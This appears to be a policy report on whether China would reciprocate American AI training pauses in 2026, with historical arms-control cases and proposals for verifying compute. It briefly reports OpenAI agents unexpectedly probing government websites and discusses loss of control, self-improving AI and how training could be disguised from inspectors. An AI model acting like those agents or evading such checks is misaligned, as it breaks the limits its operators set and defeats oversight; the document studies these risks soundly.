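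The second halt came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal websites. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that OpenAI asked about a quarter of its product engineers to focus on safety.

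Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards before training the next generation of models. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He acknowledged that smaller research runs are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

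Xataka reports that Amodei now puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay takes up between an eighth and a quarter of that, and the time is lost only once. A rival in Beijing could learn of the delay only from Anthropic's announcement, when Claude Fable 5.2 was already on sale.

The American government had not restrained AI development, so Beijing had only the restraint of two companies to answer. Trump called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a hoax, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a Guardian report. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. On 29 September the White House and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, Mascellino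 (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump said the companies should police themselves.

### The official replies

American calls to slow down had reached China before September. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said publicly that safety might require a slowdown. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), reports that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements but the government did not respond. By then, Chinese leaders were giving their own warnings. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that there would be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace with technology. He also named loss of control as a growing risk, according to The Standard's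 *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

Within days of Amodei's 12 September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering". The nationalistic state newspaper Global Times described it as a "Cold War script" with hidden provisions for containing China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes a similar phrase to Xi Jinping, but Sheehan and Zhuang quote the phrase from the newspaper, so it is poor evidence of Xi's own view.

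Later editorials in the Global Times and China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, described his plan, with its export controls, as a way to shut China out of writing the rules. They also accused American companies of smearing China to win tighter export controls, justify runaway spending and burden their American competitors with regulation.

Almost all of China's response was about how Americans talk about China rather than whether AI development should slow down. In the week of the first replies, China also published the third version of its safety framework, so Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal while its own officials were warning of recursive self-improvement, one of the main worries behind the proposal.

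Sheehan and Zhuang's explanation is that when someone combines a technology policy with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the Party will answer the attack. The statements in June and July fit this view because they drew no official criticism, though the government's silence in July did not mean it agreed. But Amodei's essay also moved the idea to the centre of American politics, which could have forced a reply whatever he had written about China.

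On 16 September the Global Times quoted two Chinese commentators who thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted only its competitors to do so. He was already wrong about OpenAI, which had announced its first pause a month earlier. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these remarks are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese specialists believe.

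### Scepticism among specialists

Sheehan and Zhuang also examined Chinese technology and business media and talked to people who work on AI policy. They found scepticism rather than rejection, with some people doubting Amodei's motives and others doubting that a slowdown was feasible. A few influential members of the policy community spoke of growing concern about frontier risks and of interest in pacing as one response. Outsiders cannot check what was said in those conversations, and people may choose their words for an American listener. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

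More senior figures spoke at a forum in Hong Kong soon after Amodei and Altman published new statements on 30 November. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* retells a South China Morning Post report on the event. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount". He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, and should restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

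That exception brings Gao closer to Amodei, who doesn't want a full stop either. Xataka reports that Amodei's limit on recursive self-improvement would begin with a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model could help train its successor. Both men would therefore restrict systems that take over their own development. They disagree about other frontier AI development, which Amodei would slow and Gao would not. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

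Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University and chaired the session, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set. If so, Gao's approach of applying a rule only to models that exceed their design could start too late. Slowing down before that point is one way to deal with the uncertainty, although neither Gao nor Xue drew that conclusion.

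Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for compulsory incident reports. But aviation regulators also ground aircraft when they find a serious fault, so the comparison allows for more halts than he suggested. In March 2019, China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American one did. A similar rule for AI would let a government halt a particular system after an accident, much as OpenAI halted its own training.

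### Has any Chinese laboratory slowed down?

The evidence suggests that Chinese companies have not slowed down. Chan wrote in September that they were, if anything, trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models. The account of the Hong Kong forum in December reports Chinese objections to slowing down and names no Chinese company that had done so.

However, neither source could rule out a quiet delay. The public knows about Anthropic's postponed training run because Amodei announced it, and Chinese laboratories publish much less about their safety decisions. A slowdown would also be hard to interpret, because laboratories short of advanced chips may have to postpone large runs, and the US government tightened the supply again in November.

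Another problem is that only twelve weeks passed between Amodei's first essay and early December. A laboratory needs about that long to train a single model, so a Chinese company that decided in September to hold back might still be releasing models it had trained earlier. Likewise, if Chinese companies treated the American pauses as a chance to catch up, the results would not begin to appear until 2027.

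### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments were already planning to talk about AI before Amodei wrote about pacing. Asia Times (2026) wrote in July that frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign of weakness and thought Washington feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month.

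Late on 25 September the White House published its summary of the summit, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, sets out its terms on AI:

- The two governments will hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November.
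- They will open a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not limited to systems more capable than people. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay, although it does not limit anyone's research.

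Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen, where China hosted the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called on the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

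The November deadline may have passed without the promised follow-up meeting on AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold one in Shenzhen, and Free Press Journal describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Gong urged the two governments to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. Chinese and American reporting rules already differ in deadline and scope.

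Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. China would help write the rules there from the start, whereas under Amodei's plan it would join only at the last step.

The summit terms don't call for restraint from either country, so neither has any to reciprocate. Chinese officials looking for a conciliatory signal from Washington would have seen the talk of guardrails, but also the November rule against renting American chips abroad.

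### Why Beijing has not followed

Distrust explains the tone of the official replies well. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China would not accept a slowdown on American companies' terms. He thinks Beijing regards AI as essential to national sovereignty and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Amodei gave Beijing grounds for that suspicion by writing that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible.

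The Hong Kong speeches suggest that distrust is not China's only reason for objecting to a slowdown. Gao's main objection was that China needs development, and Gong wanted proof of danger before anyone changed the pace. Both objections would remain if Washington lifted its chip export controls. No American official has proposed a slowdown without those controls, so nobody knows whether China would respond more favorably to one.

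Another explanation is that Chinese leaders and researchers think the danger is far off. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world. Many Americans expect a sudden leap in which software improves itself. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders judge each new piece of evidence without assuming superhuman AI is near. People with those expectations would see little reason to stop training a model because an American company had lost control of a stronger one.

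That view seems to be changing. Panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement, and some companies discuss it on investor calls. The danger to China has also become more direct. Chan reports that an American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly break into accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users.

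Chinese laboratories that are behind might not stop even if they were more afraid of AI. A laboratory that paused whenever OpenAI did would give up a chance to narrow the gap, and it could expect to learn from the American safety work anyway. This is the least flattering explanation, and it best fits how the laboratories behave. It doesn't require them to misjudge the danger or to care how Amodei writes about their government. It is also consistent with the models in which a leader can do better by pausing while its rival does better by racing.

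China's refusal to slow down in the autumn of 2026 fits all of these explanations, so it cannot by itself show which matters most. If the main obstacle is the belief that danger is distant, Chinese caution should grow as Chinese models become more capable and dangerous. If the wish to catch up matters more, Chinese laboratories should keep going until they have caught up or Beijing stops them.

OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. If American laboratories lead by six or seven months, a Chinese laboratory would have a comparable model in February or March 2027, or somewhat later, since Astra was still unreleased in August. That laboratory would then face the same decision that OpenAI faced about whether to pause, knowing that the best American models were still ahead of its own.

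## When have rival states returned restraint, and when have they exploited it?

The pauses of autumn 2026 are too recent to show whether China will return American restraint. Older cases are more useful, because defectors, memoirs and earthquake sensors have since revealed what the other side did. Most of these cases concern nuclear or biological weapons.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without waiting for a Soviet promise. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpiles, with reporters watching, and began turning its weapons laboratories over to cancer research.

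When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, in April 1972, it had already decided on a massive expansion of its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, dates the Communist Party leadership's approval to the end of 1971. The new programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest ever, and it lasted into the 1990s.

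Other governments could not check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because American and Soviet negotiators had dropped on-site inspection from Britain's draft. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military site, as Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has denied it again.

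The reasons for the Soviet expansion complicate its use as proof that a rival will exploit restraint. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion largely to pressures inside the Soviet system. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with Western genetics and found that leaders paid for weapons more readily than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov wanted to save a programme, begun in 1928, that some of his colleagues thought useless beside nuclear missiles. Nixon's view that germ weapons had little military value may even have helped those colleagues.

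Smirnov probably overcame their doubts by arguing that the Americans had lied. Soviet officials toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still working on such weapons. The usual story was that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which closing an official laboratory could not disprove.

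Zilinskas relied on interviews with scientists who did not witness the top-level decisions, and the official papers remain secret. He also thinks surprise was part of the appeal of a secret Soviet programme, since the Americans would have had no defence against new germs they did not know about. The American decision to stop may therefore have made such a programme more valuable, even though it did not cause one. The United States lost little by stopping, because it kept its nuclear weapons and its government thought it could do without germ weapons.

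### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In autumn 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort, though it thought one had a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members disagreed about what form restraint should take (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of the eight present wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the weapon, partly to set an example. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, America's atomic bombs would be enough to strike back.

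The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to make the pledge together. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued for building the hydrogen bomb in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He pointed out that scientists had also described the atomic bomb as enormously destructive before the United States built it, and that in 1945 some of the advisers had called fusion one of the most important subjects to study. Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. There he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice.

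The United States therefore never tried restraint, but there is good evidence of what the Soviet Union would have done. It had set up a group to design a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, according to sakharov.space, a website about the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the group. After its atomic test of August 1949 the government made the project a high priority, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). Sakharov wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American decision to hold back as either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead in both cases. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Sakharov did not advise Stalin, but he knew the programme from inside, and as a later dissident who won the Nobel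 Peace Prize he had no wish to flatter Stalin's government or excuse an arms race.

The Soviet Union first tested a hydrogen bomb of the same type as the American one in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Supporters of Truman's decision to develop the bomb rather than hold back cite an earlier Soviet test as proof that he acted just in time. That test, in August 1953, came only nine months after the American one. The device used some fusion, but it was largely a boosted atomic bomb.

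Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests and concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. He argued that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet test, they could have caught up in time, and that their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them meanwhile.

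McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, accepted York's technical argument in The New York Review of Books in 1982 but thought no president could have politically survived a Soviet breakthrough. He still thought the government had missed a chance, because nobody presented Truman with the option of a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have allowed research to continue and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The advisers had agreed to keep the matter secret, supporters of the bomb lobbied hard, and Truman saw only a choice between racing and unilateral restraint.

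Stalin would almost certainly not have copied American restraint, yet the United States might have held back safely because a Soviet test would have given it enough warning. The argument about China often fails to separate these two questions, whether a rival would return restraint and whether restraint would be safe if it did not.

### Gorbachev's nuclear test halt, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the United States refused to join.

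The Reagan administration continued nuclear testing during the Soviet halt, carrying out more than 20 explosions. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, that small tests were hard to detect, and that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, but dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

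Anyone with earthquake sensors could detect large Soviet nuclear tests, and in 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists from a private environmental group place instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan. The United States therefore had reasons beyond the difficulty of monitoring Soviet tests for refusing to stop its own. It wanted new warheads, and testing helped develop them whether or not the Soviet Union was testing too.

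Gorbachev gave up about 18 months of nuclear tests and could resume testing whenever he chose. His halt made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign monitoring, and in 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. Restraint that a rival does not return can therefore still help lead to a later agreement, though in this case relations were also improving more broadly.

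### Osgood's small steps

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for making gestures of restraint, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Under tit for tat, two countries that are already racing go on racing. Osgood wanted one of them to break the pattern without leaving itself defenseless against the other.

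The country announces that it means to reduce tension and says what its next step will be and when. It invites the rival to reciprocate in some way, but takes the step on the promised date even if the rival has promised nothing. Each step has to be small and easy for outsiders to check, and it must not weaken the country's ability to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If not, the country takes a few more small steps, so that the rival can't dismiss the first as a trick. If the rival attacks or takes advantage, the country answers just strongly enough to undo the gain and then returns to the plan.

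President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and ten days later the two governments agreed on a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the Kennedy experiment and treated it as support for gradual steps. But talks on a test ban were already under way, and both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep testing underground.

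Kennedy also had a recent warning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret, and within two months it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. The first explosion made it clear that the halt was over, but nobody outside had seen the preparations clearly enough to match them, and the first American tests two weeks later were small by comparison. People fear the same kind of breakout from an agreement on AI.

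### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

The quickest case of a rival returning restraint came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the cuts in January 1992.

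The two governments had needed nine years to negotiate their treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed that July. The 1991 promises were quicker to make because they had no legal force and no inspections, which also made them hard to check. Russia moved the Soviet Union's tactical warheads back to its own territory, which other governments could confirm in part, but nobody verified how many it destroyed. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises about warheads for its ground forces. By American estimates, Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads.

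Reciprocity came easily because each side already wanted to get rid of most of its tactical nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Bush feared that a collapsing Soviet state might lose control of thousands of small, portable weapons. American nuclear artillery shells in Germany had little purpose left, since the countries they could reach were no longer enemies. Bush also kept the ships' nuclear cruise missiles in storage, so he could have sent them back to sea.

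### The end of nuclear testing, 1990–96

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and Gorbachev promised in 1991 to hold off further tests. France suspended testing in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt on a reluctant President Bush, and the last American test took place on 23 September 1992. Bill Clinton extended the halt in 1993 on the understanding that other states would also refrain from testing.

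China did not stop testing nuclear weapons when the United States did. After China tested in October 1993, Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but kept to the halt. France held six more tests in 1995 and early 1996. China continued testing until 29 July 1996 and announced its own halt the next day. In September, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Seismic stations around the world recorded the tests as they happened, so there was little doubt about who had stopped.

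Of these cases, this one most resembles AI, where one country leads and the other trails. China ignored American restraint for almost four years while it finished work on smaller, more modern warheads. It then accepted a limit that left it far behind, with 45 tests against more than 1,000 American ones. This is some evidence that Beijing could accept an agreement that preserves an American lead. It also suggests that Beijing may do so only once it considers its own capabilities sufficient.

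The United States gave up little and risked little by halting its nuclear tests, however. After a thousand tests, it could maintain its warheads with old data and computer simulation, and a few dozen Chinese explosions would not have overturned the nuclear balance. Waiting four years for a Chinese response would be much riskier in AI.

### Anti-satellite missiles, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of such missiles. More than 30 other countries, most of which had never had such a missile, have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. Russia and China voted against.

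Russia and China objected that the American promise not to shoot down satellites in tests covers only one kind of test and leaves the United States free to develop other space weapons. They prefer their own treaty against weapons in space. The United States gave up little by making the promise, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite.

Radars would detect the debris from a destructive anti-satellite test within hours, so a breach would be obvious. Neither Russia nor China is known to have carried out another such test in the two and a half years after the United States promised not to, but neither had tested often before, and China's only destructive test was in 2007. The promise may have helped to make these tests less respectable, or the two countries may have had no need of one. Their votes show only that they did not want to be bound.

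### Commercial hacking, 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The United States said it already did not do this, so the agreement required more of China. In return, Washington held back sanctions it had been preparing against Chinese companies.

FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups on the networks it watched had fallen by about 90% in two years. Most of that fall came before Xi and Obama agreed in September 2015 not to support hacking for commercial gain. It began around the time American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, while Xi was reorganising the army and tightening control over its hackers. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so better hiding would also have lowered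 its count.

By late 2018 a National Security Agency official had accused China of breaking the agreement, and the Justice Department had charged two men with stealing companies' data for the Chinese security ministry. China denied the accusations. The agreement probably added to a decline in hacking that pressure had already started, but it did not last. China still wanted the secrets, and hacking is easy to deny. The 2026 dispute over copied American models also involves secrets that China wants and copying that is easy to deny.

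### Gene-edited babies, 2018

Some Western scientists feared a race with China in gene editing. In 2016, when Chinese doctors first injected a patient with edited cells, the American immunologist Carl June predicted a "Sputnik 2.0" between the two countries. Congress had already barred American regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. By the logic of the argument against unilateral restraint on AI, that ban gave China a chance to get ahead.

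In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already ruled out such pregnancies but carried no real penalty. In December 2019, a court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in China, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison.

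The world learned of the edited babies because He Jiankui announced them, so nobody knows how well China would have enforced the rule against someone who kept quiet. China punished him because he had embarrassed the country and broken a norm that its own scientists shared, not in response to the American ban. Edited babies also offered no military or commercial advantage worth defending. Still, the case disproves the claim that China will allow whatever the United States forbids, because China outlawed this practice while continuing to compete hard in gene editing.

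### What separates the cases

The table leaves out the hydrogen bomb because nobody held back, and the He Jiankui case because China was enforcing its own rule, not responding to a rival's restraint.

| Who held back | Could the rival see it? | Cost to the state holding back | Did the rival want the activity for itself? | Could the state reverse it? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
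| US, germ weapons, 1969 | Partly | Low | Yes | Slowly | Expanded in secret |
| USSR, nuclear tests, 1985 | Mostly | Moderate | Yes | Quickly | Went on testing |
| US, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low | Less than before | Quickly | Joined within two months |
| US, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low | Mostly not | In part | Joined within eight days |
| US, all nuclear tests, 1992 | Mostly | Low | Yes, until 1996 | Quickly | China joined after almost four years |
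| US, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Low | Probably | Quickly | Refused to promise, no known test by late 2024 |
| China, commercial hacking, 2015 | Poorly | High | Not applicable | Quickly | Held back sanctions, then accused China |

The rival's aims best explain the results. When it had its own reasons to continue, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons and the Reagan administration did with tests, it continued despite the other side's restraint. When it had lost interest or could get much of what it wanted in another way, it quickly showed restraint too.

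Washington could see most of Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing and ignored it, so visibility alone did not bring reciprocity. It did help the country that held back, which could tell when its rival had broken a limit and respond. The Americans had no such warning about Soviet germ weapons for years. A small sacrifice did little to persuade the rival, and might even make the gesture look empty, but it limited the damage when the rival refused to reciprocate. The ability to start again gave Gorbachev similar protection in 1987, and would have given it to Truman if York was right.

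### A biased sample and a different technology

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, such as a betrayal or a sudden agreement. Cases where both rivals quietly lost interest get less attention. In the early Cold War, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union both tested weapons meant to spread radioactive dust, then gave them up without a treaty or much public notice. Undetected cheating is also missing from the record. States tend to hold back when they expect a good response or have little to lose, so the successes don't show what would happen if the United States held back on something it valued as much as AI. Seven or eight cases, most between the same two countries, are not enough to estimate how often rivals return restraint.

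Frontier AI largely fails the condition that mattered most, because China wants powerful models for its economy, its army and its independence from American technology. The record therefore gives little reason to expect China to copy a costly American slowdown simply because the United States offers one. China is more likely to match a narrower limit on something it also fears, such as systems that rewrite themselves without human approval.

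AI is also a commercial product. Nixon and Bush could give orders about weapons that their governments owned and that had no customers. A president who wanted to slow AI would have to restrain private companies that earn money from each new model and whose customers could switch to foreign suppliers. Of the cases here, only the hacking agreement directly affected commercial profit, and it was among the least durable.

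A company can easily restart a paused training run, but a rival's progress during the pause is hard to reverse. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, and that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive. A state could delete a dangerous model and still have no way to prove that it had kept no copy. By contrast, a state that breaks a nuclear test ban reveals the violation and still has to build the weapons.

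The dominance that AI might bring also weakens promises that would have been credible in the Cold War. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise made today may mean little once AI has made the country that made it much stronger, and a later government may not feel bound by it. Putin's denial of what Yeltsin had admitted about germ weapons shows how quickly a new leader can reverse a predecessor. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or expect it to be temporary, because they then have less to fear from a broken promise.

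Restraint was easier to trust with nuclear weapons than it is with AI. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a country had to set off a huge explosion, which others could detect, before it could rely on a hydrogen bomb. A company can train and test an AI model inside a data centre, and from outside it would look much like any other work on the same chips.

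## Could each state check that the other is holding back?

A government can match a rival's restraint only if it knows about it. If Beijing ordered its laboratories to stop training stronger models and Washington couldn't tell, American policy would probably stay the same. Washington might also suspect a secret programme that did not exist. The KGB, for example, told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons after the United States had stopped. Verification, or checking that another state is keeping to a limit, would have to address both undetected restraint and false suspicion.

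China would have to show that no laboratory in the country was training a forbidden model, and a negative claim like this is the hardest kind to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such claims are hard to check. Inspectors would need to watch the compute a country had declared and also look for compute it had hidden.

### What inspectors could look at

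Proposals for verification usually start with compute, as does the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than ideas that can be stored on a laptop.

| What to check | How | What exists in December 2026 | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
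| Data centres | Each state declares its sites, and the other compares the list with satellite pictures and power use | Satellites and power records, but no exchange of lists | Small or military sites |
| Chips | Inspectors follow them from the factory to the data centre | Sales records and export licences, but no joint count | Smuggled chips and old stock |
| Training runs | Devices record a data centre's traffic, and inspectors re-run samples of its work | Designs and prototypes | Training that looks like ordinary use |
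| Companies | Outside evaluators see unreleased models and logs | Limited access with the companies' consent, none for a rival state | Whatever the company conceals |

Counting new chips is easier than finding old ones, because a handful of factories make nearly all the new ones. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to work. Chips already sold are a bigger problem, partly because nobody has a reliable count of those smuggled into China. Neither army is likely to welcome foreign inspectors in its data centres.

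Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. In outline, such a check would work like this:

1. The owner declares each job that the chips run.
2. Devices on the cables record a digital fingerprint of the data going in and out.
3. The inspectors pick some jobs at random, and the owner hands over the original data, which must match the fingerprints.
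4. A computer that the inspectors trust runs those jobs again and compares the results.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the work. If they re-ran one job in a thousand, an owner who falsified 1,000 jobs would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsified 5,000 would have a 99% chance. A large training run would involve far more jobs than that. But matching results prove only that the owner ran the declared program. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the program was training a model or serving customers, and researchers have no reliable general method for telling the two apart when the owner tries to disguise one as the other.

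A cruder method is to slow the connections between racks of chips. Answering customers' questions takes little capacity, while the chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the whole model. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need 28 hours to send a one-terabyte update. Engineers are developing training methods that exchange updates less often, so this limit may become less effective.

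These tools are not ready for use between hostile states. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum product but were still finishing the technical papers. Barnett adds that the equipment must withstand attacks by a state, which no prototype has been shown to do.

Evaluators inside companies can observe actual practice more closely, but they mostly serve the company and its own government. METR, an American group that tests frontier models, has to justify in advance each piece of information it wants to publish, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*. Beijing would learn little from an evaluator who could not publish, and it might not believe an American evaluator who could. Putting Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic would solve the problem of trust, but their access would create a much larger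 problem for American security agencies.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is built around verification. It describes a scenario that the group recommends but doesn't expect. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies continue to train and sell models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate.

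Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described two further terms in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Developers would publish their research methods, which would help safety work and make cheating easier to spot. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy or switch off the data centres the other had built since signing. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

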